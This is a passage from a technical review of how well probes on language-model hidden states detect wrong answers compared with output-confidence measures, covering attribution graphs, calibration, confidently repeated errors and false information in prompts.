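| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | A reasoning step | Average over the step | 0.2–6.6% | AUROC 0.53–0.56 |
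| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | An intermediate answer on MATH | Last token | About 23% | AUROC 0.84 |
| Sun and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | The first digit of a sum | Equals sign | 50% | Over 90% accuracy |
| de Varda and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | The answer to an arithmetic problem, in advance | Last token of the prompt | 20% | AUROC 0.93 |

The model is unlikely to be the main reason, given de Varda and colleagues' result. Zhao and colleagues found that using the last token was slightly worse than averaging over the whole step, although averaging could blur a signal that sits at one token. The labels differ more, because a wrong step may involve a dropped bracket or a misread problem, whereas Sun and colleagues' probes only had to detect a wrong digit. When Sun and colleagues moved from isolated sums to sums inside written reasoning, accuracy fell to between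 80% and 90%.

Class balance probably matters too, because it affects what a probe can learn, though it doesn't directly change the AUROC. Only 0.2% of Boolean steps were wrong, so the training data contained about 200 errors, while each hidden state has 4,096 numbers to fit. CRV's graph summary has far fewer numbers. De Varda and colleagues gave the rarer wrong answers extra weight in training, but Zhao and colleagues don't mention doing this.

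The choice of layer also suggests that the probes had trouble learning. For Boolean expressions and GSM8K, layer 0 did best on a small validation set, but this layer holds the token embeddings, before the model has done any computation. If the choice of layer was unreliable because there were so few errors, the probe scores understate what hidden states contain. But de Varda and colleagues' problems varied in the number of terms and digits, so much of their 0.93 may come from differences in difficulty. Training a last-token probe on Zhao and colleagues' steps, with errors given more weight, would show how much of CRV's lead comes from the graph.

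### Does the model use its usual circuit?

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular task. De Varda and colleagues tested whether a model is more likely to solve an unfamiliar version of a problem correctly when it uses the same circuit as for the familiar version. They gave 13 base models the same arithmetic problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87% with digits, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian.

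To find the circuit for digits, they compared problems such as $x$ = "44 + 22" with a sign-flipped version $x'$ = "44 − 22". $M$ measures how strongly the model prefers the answer it gave to $x$ over the one it gave to $x'$, scaled to be 1 on $x$ and 0 on $x'$. Each neuron $i$ then gets the score

$$\text{attrib}_i = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\nabla_i M$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation and $\nabla_i M$ is how fast $M$ changes with it. If the activation is 3 on $x$ and 1 on $x'$, and the rate is 0.1, the score is 0.2: copying the neuron's value from $x$ into the run on $x'$ should restore about 20% of the preference. The top 1% of neurons form the circuit. For a problem in words, the total score of these neurons is its circuit loading, which can be computed without knowing the right answer.

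Models more often answered correctly on problems with higher loading. The median correlation across models was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. An answer with very low loading was almost certainly wrong, but one with high loading could be right or wrong, because a model can use the usual circuit and still make a mistake.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers compared loading against two probes trained on digit problems and against output confidence. The table shows how much of the variation in correctness their analysis attributed to loading and to the entropy of the first answer token, which was the best output-level measure.

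| | Circuit loading | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Loading did at least as well as either probe in every language, though the probes had to transfer from digits to words. It also provided information that the other measures did not. But entropy, which takes almost no computation, did as well as loading in English and clearly better in Spanish and Italian. For someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right, the circuit would at best supplement measures taken from the output.

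### The graph is not the computation

A classifier can detect errors from an attribution graph even if the graph misrepresents how the model works, as long as right and wrong steps produce different graphs. But the graph can explain an error only if it represents the model's computation accurately, and it may not, because its features belong to a replacement model.

Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was harder because it left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from its own experiments. Error nodes correct the remaining differences, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the corrected replacement behaves identically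 to the original only on the input being studied, and not necessarily on any other. Even on that input, the replacement may produce the same output by a different method.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that a replacement with a different design and more capacity may learn an entirely different internal structure from the model's. They also note that an attribution graph, unlike a computational graph, doesn't record the function that connects two nodes, only how strongly one influenced the other, so the model's output can't be calculated from the graph alone. They make the same criticism of their own graphs, which they build from the model's parameters without a replacement.

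The method also holds attention fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another. In the acronym example, the word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the model directed its attention. If a reasoning step goes wrong because the model attended to the wrong number, the graph may show that number's influence but not why the model attended to it.

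The features may also vary between training runs of the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that the features that reappeared when they retrained a transcoder were mostly those that closely matched a single neuron in the original model. Other features varied much more between runs. Keeping only the most active original neurons, with a small trained correction, gave predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did. CRV's multiplication feature was in the last layer, where neuron-like features are common, so it may be stable, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

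Intervening on the original model partly checks whether a graph is accurate, because a badly wrong graph would tend to predict effects that don't appear. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a graph in which a "Texas" feature activates before the model answers "Austin". When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". Zhao and colleagues state that they ran all their analysis on the replacement model, so their two corrections are weaker evidence about the original.

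CRV also requires a lot of compute. Zhao and colleagues trained the transcoders on 32 high-end GPUs, and every reasoning step needs its own graph. They describe the method as a scientific instrument and consider it too compute-intensive for routine checking. They tested it on only one model, which has 8 billion parameters and writes short solutions. They deliberately avoided reasoning models because searching and backtracking would make single steps harder to study.

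## Do hidden states carry information that the output lacks?

A model computes its token probabilities from its last hidden state, so that hidden state contains at least as much information as the probabilities. The full list of probabilities also usually determines the last hidden state, apart from its scale, because a vocabulary has far more tokens than a hidden state has numbers. However, output-level confidence measures reduce this list to a single number, whereas a probe can use any layer and any token, and it learns from labelled answers which features matter.

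Using hidden states usually makes it easier to predict whether an answer is right than using the output alone, but the gain is often much smaller than a probe's own AUROC suggests. The size of the gain depends heavily on the choice of output baseline, which is the output-level measure that the probe is compared with.

### Right answers that a model encodes but doesn't give

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, argued that hidden states contain a lot more information than the output shows. They let four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions freely and looked for the tokens where a probe works best. Many earlier probes read the last token of the response. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", that token comes well after "Hartford", the part that is right or wrong. Orgad and colleagues instead had a language model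 pick out the exact answer and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the answer's last token.

The table shows the AUROC on trivia questions, on questions about who a pronoun refers to (Winobias) and on mathematics. The output baseline in each column is the best of six measures: the mean token score, the lowest token score and P(True), each applied to the whole response or only to the exact answer.

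| | TriviaQA | Winobias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, best output score | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 7B, probe on the last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B, probe on the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, best output score | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B, probe on the last token | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, probe on the exact answer | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

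The probe on the exact answer scored higher in every comparison, by 0.04 to 0.33. Some of its success on trivia probably reflects question difficulty, since a probe at the end of the question, before Mistral had written anything, reached 0.76.

The output scores often improved too when measured at the exact answer. For Llama on mathematics, the AUROC of the lowest token score rose from 0.75 to 0.89. Moving only the probe to the exact answer would have made its lead over this score 0.20 instead of 0.06.

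The probe also learned from labelled answers to the same set of questions, while the output scores used no labels. When Orgad and colleagues trained the probe on one set of questions and tested it on another, it rarely did better than the lowest token score. The exceptions were mostly pairs of sets that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

Orgad and colleagues' other argument concerns questions that a model usually gets wrong. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select one, which raised accuracy on all three tasks. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions, including those where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. They conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still keep giving a wrong one.

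However, a majority vote is always wrong on questions where more than half of the samples repeat the same mistake, so almost any other rule would do better there. The experiment also compared the probe with a random choice among the 30 answers and with the response the model gives when it always takes the most probable token. None of these is a confidence score, so the experiment doesn't show whether P(True) or token probability could have picked the same right answers.

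*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compares a probe with scores based on a model's token probabilities. It measures how often each score ranks a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question, which is similar to the within-question AUROC. The paper defines a model as having hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal computation does clearly better on this measure than every score based on its token probabilities.

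The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about manufacturers, record labels, authors and people's spouses. Each model wrote 1,000 answers per question, and they added the reference answer if it was missing. The probe ranked more pairs correctly than the answer's probability, its length-corrected probability or P(True) did. The average relative gap between the probe and the best output score was 40%. For example, the gap would be 40% if the best output score ranked 50% of pairs correctly and the probe 70%. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

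On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Repeated sampling could not have found these answers in any realistic number of attempts.

This is the best evidence that hidden states contain information the usual output scores miss, but it doesn't meet the definition, which requires the probe to beat every possible output score. Gekhman and colleagues tested three output scores without training any of them on labels, but trained the probe on about 2,000 questions. A classifier that combined several output scores might have closed part of the gap.

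### A large lead over a weak baseline

On multiple-choice questions, a probe's lead can depend on how the researchers get the model's own answer. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, take 50 questions with known answers and append each option to its question in turn. They average the hidden states after the right options, subtract the average after the wrong ones, and get a direction $\hat\delta$. An option $a$ to a new question $q$ then gets the score

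$$s(a) = \hat\delta \cdot h(q, a)$$

where $h$ is the rescaled hidden state at the end of the option. The option with the highest score is the direction's answer.

There are two common ways to get an answer to such a question from the output. Cloze scoring shows the model only the question and computes the probability the model assigns to the text of each option. Lettered prompting lists all the options and compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Cloze scoring has the wording problem described earlier.

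*Correctness Is a Direction* uses cloze scoring as its main baseline. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 2B chose the right option 44.4% of the time with cloze scoring and 66.5% with the direction. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the direction's lead on ARC-Challenge and MMLU reached 32.0 percentage points. The method depends on the wrong options. When Armstrong and colleagues replaced the hidden states for wrong options in the subtraction with the hidden state after a question with no answer, Gemma's accuracy fell to 27.6%, because the resulting direction mostly reflects the presence of any answer, right or wrong. The paper suggests that the hidden states contain more information about correctness than the model uses in its output.

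Part of the direction's lead over the output score may come from a weak prompt. Both were taken from prompts that show one option at a time, so the model couldn't compare the options. A lettered prompt allows that comparison, and the model might then choose the right answer more often. A fairer test would take both the output score and the hidden states from the lettered prompt.

The direction's lead over cloze scoring was largest on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions, at 38.1 to 51.8 percentage points. This is possibly because the questions are meant to make the common answer wrong, and a model trained to continue ordinary text may give that answer a high probability. A direction learned from fifty labelled examples can correct for that, but it might equally pick up how the true answers in this set tend to be worded. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, a direction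 learned from ARC-Challenge did not transfer to TruthfulQA, which fits either explanation.

### Adding hidden states to a strong baseline

A probe that loses to the output baseline can still be useful if it catches different errors, and one that wins may add little. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested this directly by predicting errors with and without the hidden states:

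$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S^* + H) - \text{AUROC}(S^*)$$

$S^*$ is a baseline built from five sources:

- the answer itself, such as the chosen letter
- its form, such as its length
- its text
- signals from generation, such as token scores and agreement among repeated answers
- the prompt

Each source has its own classifier, and a second-stage classifier learns to combine their scores. For $S^* + H$, the second stage also receives a probe's score. Everything else stays the same, including the split between training and test questions.

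Both tasks come from computer security. In one, open recall, the model reads the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and gives its catalogue number. The answer counts as an error if it contains a number that doesn't exist. The other is a multiple-choice test.

| AUROC gained by adding hidden states | Open recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.002 | 0.029 |
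| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.004 | 0.060 |

When the baseline for Llama also included the full text of the response, the multiple-choice gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 (95% interval 0.026 to 0.052).

Used alone, the probes did better on open recall than on multiple choice, but they added almost nothing on open recall. For Qwen, a classifier that used only the catalogue numbers in the answer had an AUROC of 0.98, which left hardly any room for improvement. Whether a number exists depends on the number alone, and the same numbers could appear in both the training and the test data. The figure of 0.004 therefore reflects this task more than hidden states in general.

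The multiple-choice result is more informative. A probe also outperformed the text features that Subhnil and colleagues used as their baseline. A gain of 0.03 to 0.06, as on the multiple-choice test, may justify running a probe where errors have serious consequences, but it is much smaller than an AUROC of 0.8 or 0.9 for the probe alone would suggest.

### Taking out what confidence already explains

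Another way to measure what a probe adds is partial correlation, the correlation between two quantities after removing what a third one explains about both. Let $x$ be a probe's score, $y$ the size of the model's error and $z$ the model's lack of confidence. With one control variable, the formula is

$$\rho_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{\rho_{xy} - \rho_{xz}\,\rho_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{xz}^2)(1-\rho_{yz}^2)}}$$

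Suppose the probe has a correlation of 0.5 with the error and 0.6 with lack of confidence, and lack of confidence has a correlation of 0.7 with the error. The numerator is $0.5 - 0.42 = 0.08$, the denominator is about 0.57, and the partial correlation is 0.14. Lack of confidence accounts for most of the probe's correlation with the error.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, applied this to a range of open models, using ranks instead of raw values. The main controls were the probability of the most likely next token and the overall size of the hidden state. With these controls, the probe's correlation with the error fell from 0.51 to 0.29 for the smallest version of GPT-2. It fell to 0.21 when the controls included the entropy of the next-token distribution. In a separate test, Carmichael trained a small network to predict the error from the last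 layer and added its prediction to the two original controls, which left a correlation of 0.14. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed an average of 60% of the correlation, with a range of 44% to 76%.

This study measures error as per-token loss, the negative log of the probability the model gave to the next token in a Wikipedia text, rather than as whether an answer is wrong. A model can have a low loss on a false sentence and a high loss on a true one with unusual wording. Loss is also tied to confidence by definition, because when the model's most likely token is the one that comes next, the loss is the negative log of that token's probability. Confidence should therefore explain much of the loss, but the share it explains could well differ when the measure is whether an answer is right or wrong.

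Carmichael also tested the probes as monitors on reading comprehension, medical questions and TruthfulQA, without training them on these tasks. The probe and token confidence each flagged 20% of cases. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, the probe caught errors that token confidence missed, and these made up 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors.

Catching some errors that confidence misses doesn't show that a probe is a useful supplement, because a monitor that flags cases at random would also catch some. If confidence catches 35% of the errors, a random monitor that flags a fifth of all cases will catch a fifth of the other 65%, or 13% of all errors. Carmichael calculated such a baseline for GPT-2 on ordinary text, where 14.9% of the errors were caught by the probe but missed by confidence, compared with 13.0% for a random monitor. There is no such calculation for the three question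 sets. On the fluent falsehoods in TruthfulQA, the probes were close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.57. Armstrong and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA may differ because of the labels, since their direction was derived from right and wrong answers and Carmichael's probes were trained on prediction errors on Wikipedia.

### Length, difficulty and the visible text

A probe can indirectly pick up confidence, trace length and question difficulty, all of which predict errors. Kirin controlled for all three in a looped model, which runs the same 48 layers four times on every token and so produces four hidden states per layer. The table gives AUROCs for logic questions.

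| What the probe reads | Baseline | Baseline alone | Hidden states alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text up to the final-answer line | Length and token confidence | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| First 48 tokens of reasoning | Token confidence | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| First 48 tokens of reasoning | Token confidence and question features | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The last two rows use the same answers. The gain from the hidden states fell from 0.15 to 0.05 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.11) when the baseline included the question features, such as the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. Some of that fall may be due to a change in how Kirin combined the two sources. In the first two rows, the method compressed about 24,600 hidden-state values together with a few baseline features, which left the baseline features with almost no weight, so "Both" equals "Hidden states alone" in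 those rows.

In Kirin's same-question pairs, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, while token confidence and the question features did so only 52% of the time. But a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens reached 75%. The hidden states contained information that token confidence lacked, but most of it was apparently also in the text.

That information may have been whether a trace was heading for an early conclusion, which on these questions was more often wrong. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer was the first to state a conclusion. The probe preferred the right answer in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer concluded first, and in only 52% of the others.

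*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) also compared attempts at the same problem, using diffusion language models that write code. These models start with partly masked text and fill it in over several rounds, so they can still revise many parts of a program at once. In all six models, probes separated programs that passed their tests from those that failed. The probes also worked when the programs differed only by a small edit, such as `<=` in place of `<`, with AUROCs of about 0.67 to 0.69 on DiffuCoder, so they weren't just detecting good style.

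However, the probes did not consistently outperform the models' own confidence. For DiffuCoder, the AUROC was 0.842 for the probe and 0.838 for token entropy. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary model that writes one token at a time, it was 0.677 for the probe and 0.703 for the probability of the program. Neither difference means much, because the comparisons used only 19 and 56 problems, respectively. Miglani and colleagues did not report a combination of the two measures, so it is also unclear whether the probe and the confidence score catch the same errors.

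### Which models carry the extra signal?

The extra signal varies a lot between models, and the results conflict on which models have it. After controlling for confidence, Carmichael found a correlation of 0.26 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B, which is close to what a useless probe might get. But in Li and colleagues' multiple-choice test, hidden states added about twice as much for Llama 3.1 8B as for Qwen2.5 7B.

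Results also conflict for a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes trained on the hidden state just before the answer with classifiers that used only the question's words, length or subject area. On two sets of trivia questions, the Llama probe was 21 to 25 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers. This lead was 5.7 times as large as the Qwen3-1.7B probe's on one set and 2.2 times as large on the other. Carmichael, however, ranks the same Llama model near the bottom, with a correlation of 0.09.

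Both results can be right because the studies use different baselines. Llama's hidden states may indicate whether it can answer a question when the question's wording doesn't, but its token probabilities may indicate the same thing. Kazei's probe would then look excellent compared with the wording, and Carmichael's would look useless compared with the probabilities. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also predict different things and neither tried the other's baseline.

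In the Pythia models, which were trained in nearly the same way at every size, Carmichael found the extra signal in six configurations but hardly any in models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads. One of these 24-layer models showed the signal early in training and later lost it, even as its predictions improved. A developer who wants to rely on a probe therefore has to test it on the exact model in use, even if it worked on a smaller or earlier one.

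### Rescaling can change the winner

Everything so far concerns how well a score ranks answers, which is separate from how well it is calibrated. Comparing the calibration of probes and output scores before rescaling can be unfair to output scores. A probe is trained on labelled answers to estimate the probability that an answer is right. The entropy of a set of sampled answers is not a probability, so its raw ECE is bound to be poor.

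Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured several scores for Qwen3.5-9B before and after Platt scaling. Platt scaling replaces a score $s$ with $\sigma(as + b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are fitted to labelled answers. It keeps the answers in the same order by score, or reverses the order if $a$ is negative. The paper calls one of its output-based scores "computed confidence".

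| | ECE, raw | ECE, rescaled | Brier score, raw | Brier score, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among answers | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Entropy of the answers | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |
| Computed confidence | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.255 | 0.187 |
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |

The nonlinear probe had the lowest raw ECE, and computed confidence had one of the highest. After rescaling, computed confidence had the lowest ECE and the linear probe had the highest. The linear probe still had the best Brier score, by 0.003, which suggests that it separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the other methods did, even though its probabilities were less well calibrated.

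A low ECE after rescaling can hide larger errors on individual datasets. Shi and colleagues also fitted one rescaling to several datasets together, using output scores from three commercial models. The ECE over all the data fell to between 0.04 and 0.09, but within single datasets it stayed between 0.14 and 0.18, so someone who uses a model for one kind of task would face the larger error.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

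A reader who comes across a claim that a probe beats the output, or the reverse, can check it against the following points.

1. **Is the output baseline a good one?** It should include several scores, read at the exact answer where there is one. If the question has fixed options, the model should see them all.
2. **Did both sides learn from the same labels?** A trained probe against an untrained output score is partly a test of training. The remedy is to train a classifier on the output scores too.
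3. **Does the baseline include cheap predictors other than confidence?** Length, features of the question and a classifier that reads the text are the important ones. If the text reader does as well as the probe, nobody needs access to the model's internals.
4. **How much do the hidden states add?** The gain over the baseline, with its margin of error, matters more than the probe's AUROC. Handing thousands of hidden-state values and a few output scores to one classifier can drown out the output scores, so it is safer to reduce the hidden states to a single score first.
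5. **Are there comparisons within questions?** A probe meant to choose among several answers to one question has to do well on right and wrong answers to the same question.
6. **Who chose the layer, and on which data?** Kazei took the best of 29 layers for the probe and the best of four baselines, and warns that a lead of a point or two can then appear without any real signal. Miglani and colleagues chose the layer using the same scores they reported, which also favours the probe. A separate set of questions for this choice avoids the problem.
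7. **Did the researchers rescale every score before comparing calibration?** All the scores should get the same labelled answers for this, and the ECE should be given for each dataset separately.
8. **What would a random monitor catch?** A count of errors that only the probe found means little without this figure.
9. **Does the advantage survive on new kinds of questions?** Orgad and colleagues' probe lost most of its lead when the task changed, and a user's questions will rarely match the ones a probe was trained on.

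## Which wrong answers escape both kinds of measure?

A wrong answer can have a high token probability, appear in every sample and produce hidden states much like those of a right answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that this happens when a model draws on a real association with the subject of the question. Given the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model may write "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu" because Obama's name appears so often alongside Chicago. With an obscure name such as Brenda Johnston, the model has nothing to recall and may pick a plausible city like Portland.

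### Errors that resemble recall

Cheang and colleagues wrote 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth to compare the two kinds of error. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B completed each prompt. For every wrong answer, the researchers blocked attention to the person's name and measured how far the output probabilities shifted. They called the error associated if the shift was larger than the average for right answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

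The table shows the AUROC for separating each kind of error from right answers. Each probe was trained on 1,000 right answers and 1,000 errors of that kind.

| | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
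| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The answer's probability was no better than chance at detecting associated errors. The best probe found some signal, but not enough to rely on. At a cut-off of 0.5, detection caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of right answers, compared with 87% and 8% for unassociated errors.

This similarity comes partly from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They classed errors as associated if they depended strongly on the name, so these errors were bound to resemble right answers in that respect. They acknowledge this but point to a separate test in which they corrupted the hidden states of the name and of the last token. Each change affected right answers and associated errors in much the same way.

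Associated errors are mostly about well-known people. They made up about 1% of all errors about the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, but 29% of those about the people with the most. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, these errors may be more common in practice than in the test as a whole.

Training a model to decline such questions didn't work well either. After training on unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. That was about the same as the 29.5% it declined of the questions it could answer correctly. Training on the associated errors themselves raised the 28% to only 33%.

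Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people whose surnames predicted facts such as birth city with a chosen probability. A model that has learned this misleading association can answer confidently about a person it has never read about. As the association grew stronger, perplexity, entropy and probes all became much worse at detecting errors.

The same researchers then tested real models, including GPT-5, on factual questions. They measured how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appeared together in Wikipedia articles. Stated confidence and agreement among ten answers rose with this overlap, even when the answers were wrong. In the two open models whose hidden states they could read, most detection methods were barely better than chance where the overlap was greatest.

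They also prove, for a highly simplified type of model, that generalising well requires relying on such correlations. If a model only memorised its training examples, unfamiliar cases would be easy to detect, but the model could hardly answer anything new.

### Errors that the model repeats every time

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes in every sample, but a probe might. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested this by drawing 15 extra samples for each wrong answer. They called the error consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions.

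| | Consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Across four models and two sets of questions, probes trained on the same kind of question had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on consistent errors. These errors were harder to detect, but the probes still did much better than chance. They also did better than probes did on associated errors, probably because the two studies selected different errors. A model can repeat an answer without basing it on an association with the subject. The questions in Tan and colleagues' test also varied more, so a probe could learn which topics the model often gets wrong.

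In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. If this pattern continues, the remaining errors in better models will be harder to detect on average.

### A familiar name can switch off "I can't answer"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a mechanism that can produce confident errors about familiar subjects. They used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024. In a chat, features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default. Features for familiar people and topics suppress them, which lets the model answer.

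When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model gives its default response, an apology, because the name is unfamiliar and nothing suppresses it. For Michael Jordan, the familiar-name features suppress the default and the model answers "Basketball". The researchers tested this explanation by strengthening these features on the Batkin question, which made the model name a seemingly random sport. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical", which suggest uncertainty.

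The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Some of the familiar-name features were active and partly suppressed the model's default of declining to answer. When Lindsey and colleagues weakened these features enough, the model declined.

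The familiar-name features were less active for Karpathy than for Jordan, so a probe measuring their strength might have given some warning. But this is only one case, and the explanation is incomplete. The interventions had to be very strong to have an effect, and strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question. The researchers report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

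### What models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy

Training a model to recognise its own mistakes is one possible fix. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to do this on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering a question, each model predicted its accuracy, meaning the probability it would give to the right option. A linear probe on the last layer produced the prediction, and the training adjusted both the probe and a small set of added weights in the model.

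The test questions came from categories left out of training. Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated with their accuracy at 0.04. After training, the probe's prediction correlated with accuracy at 0.73. Part of the improvement may come from switching from a written number to a probe.

Yax and colleagues then checked whether the predictions followed accuracy or output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are:

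$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it prefers, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the preferred option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

The table shows how strongly the predictions of Qwen3.5-9B correlated with each quantity.

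| Training and test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The arithmetic test problems closely resembled the training problems, but the medical test questions covered different topics. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on science or medicine, their predictions also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For individual questions, too, the less a question resembled the training data, the closer the prediction tended to be to consistency.

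A score that tracks consistency can't flag a wrong answer that the model gives consistently, because an equally consistent right answer would get the same score. The Qwen model predicted high accuracy on many of the medical questions where it gave the right option almost no probability. Its prediction never fell below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although its actual accuracy often did. The correlation is 0.81 despite these failures because when the model concentrates its probability on one option, that option is usually right.

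Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, because its training text contains mistakes, and that both beliefs may produce the same internal signal. On questions close to the training data, predictions of whether an answer is right also reflect what the model has learned about its past results, much as an outside observer could learn which subjects a student finds difficult. This knowledge comes from answers that someone has already marked, so it doesn't carry over to unfamiliar topics.

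When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, its predictions still followed consistency but mostly stopped following accuracy, so the result doesn't come only from reading the last layer, which the model uses to compute its output probabilities. The study covers only fairly small models that answered without written reasoning, so reasoning models may behave differently.

### False information in the prompt

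A model can also become confidently wrong about something it normally gets right. Many systems add retrieved documents or earlier messages to the prompt, some of which may be false. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) took 3,000 questions with supporting passages and had another model add plausible mistakes to the passages. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each question 15 times without a passage, with the correct one and with the false one.

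The study's measure of uncertainty uses the raw scores $a_k$ that the model gives to the $K$ most likely next tokens, before the softmax:

$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)}$$

The formula treats high raw scores as strong evidence, so they lower the uncertainty. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B has to name the US president. Without a passage, the five token scores shown range from 4.6 to 30.6, and the uncertainty is 0.045. With a passage claiming that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, the five scores shown range from 8.3 to 45.3. The model now gives the invented name, but the uncertainty falls to 0.033.

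The researchers looked at questions that a model usually got right without a passage but wrong with the false one. With the false passage, the distribution of uncertainty became narrower and generally shifted lower, although a passage that contradicts what the model has learned should ideally make it more uncertain. This comparison used only the most certain tokens in each response, so uncertainty may still have been high for other tokens. The formula also depends on the absolute size of the raw scores, so adding the same amount to every score would lower the measured uncertainty without changing any token's probability.

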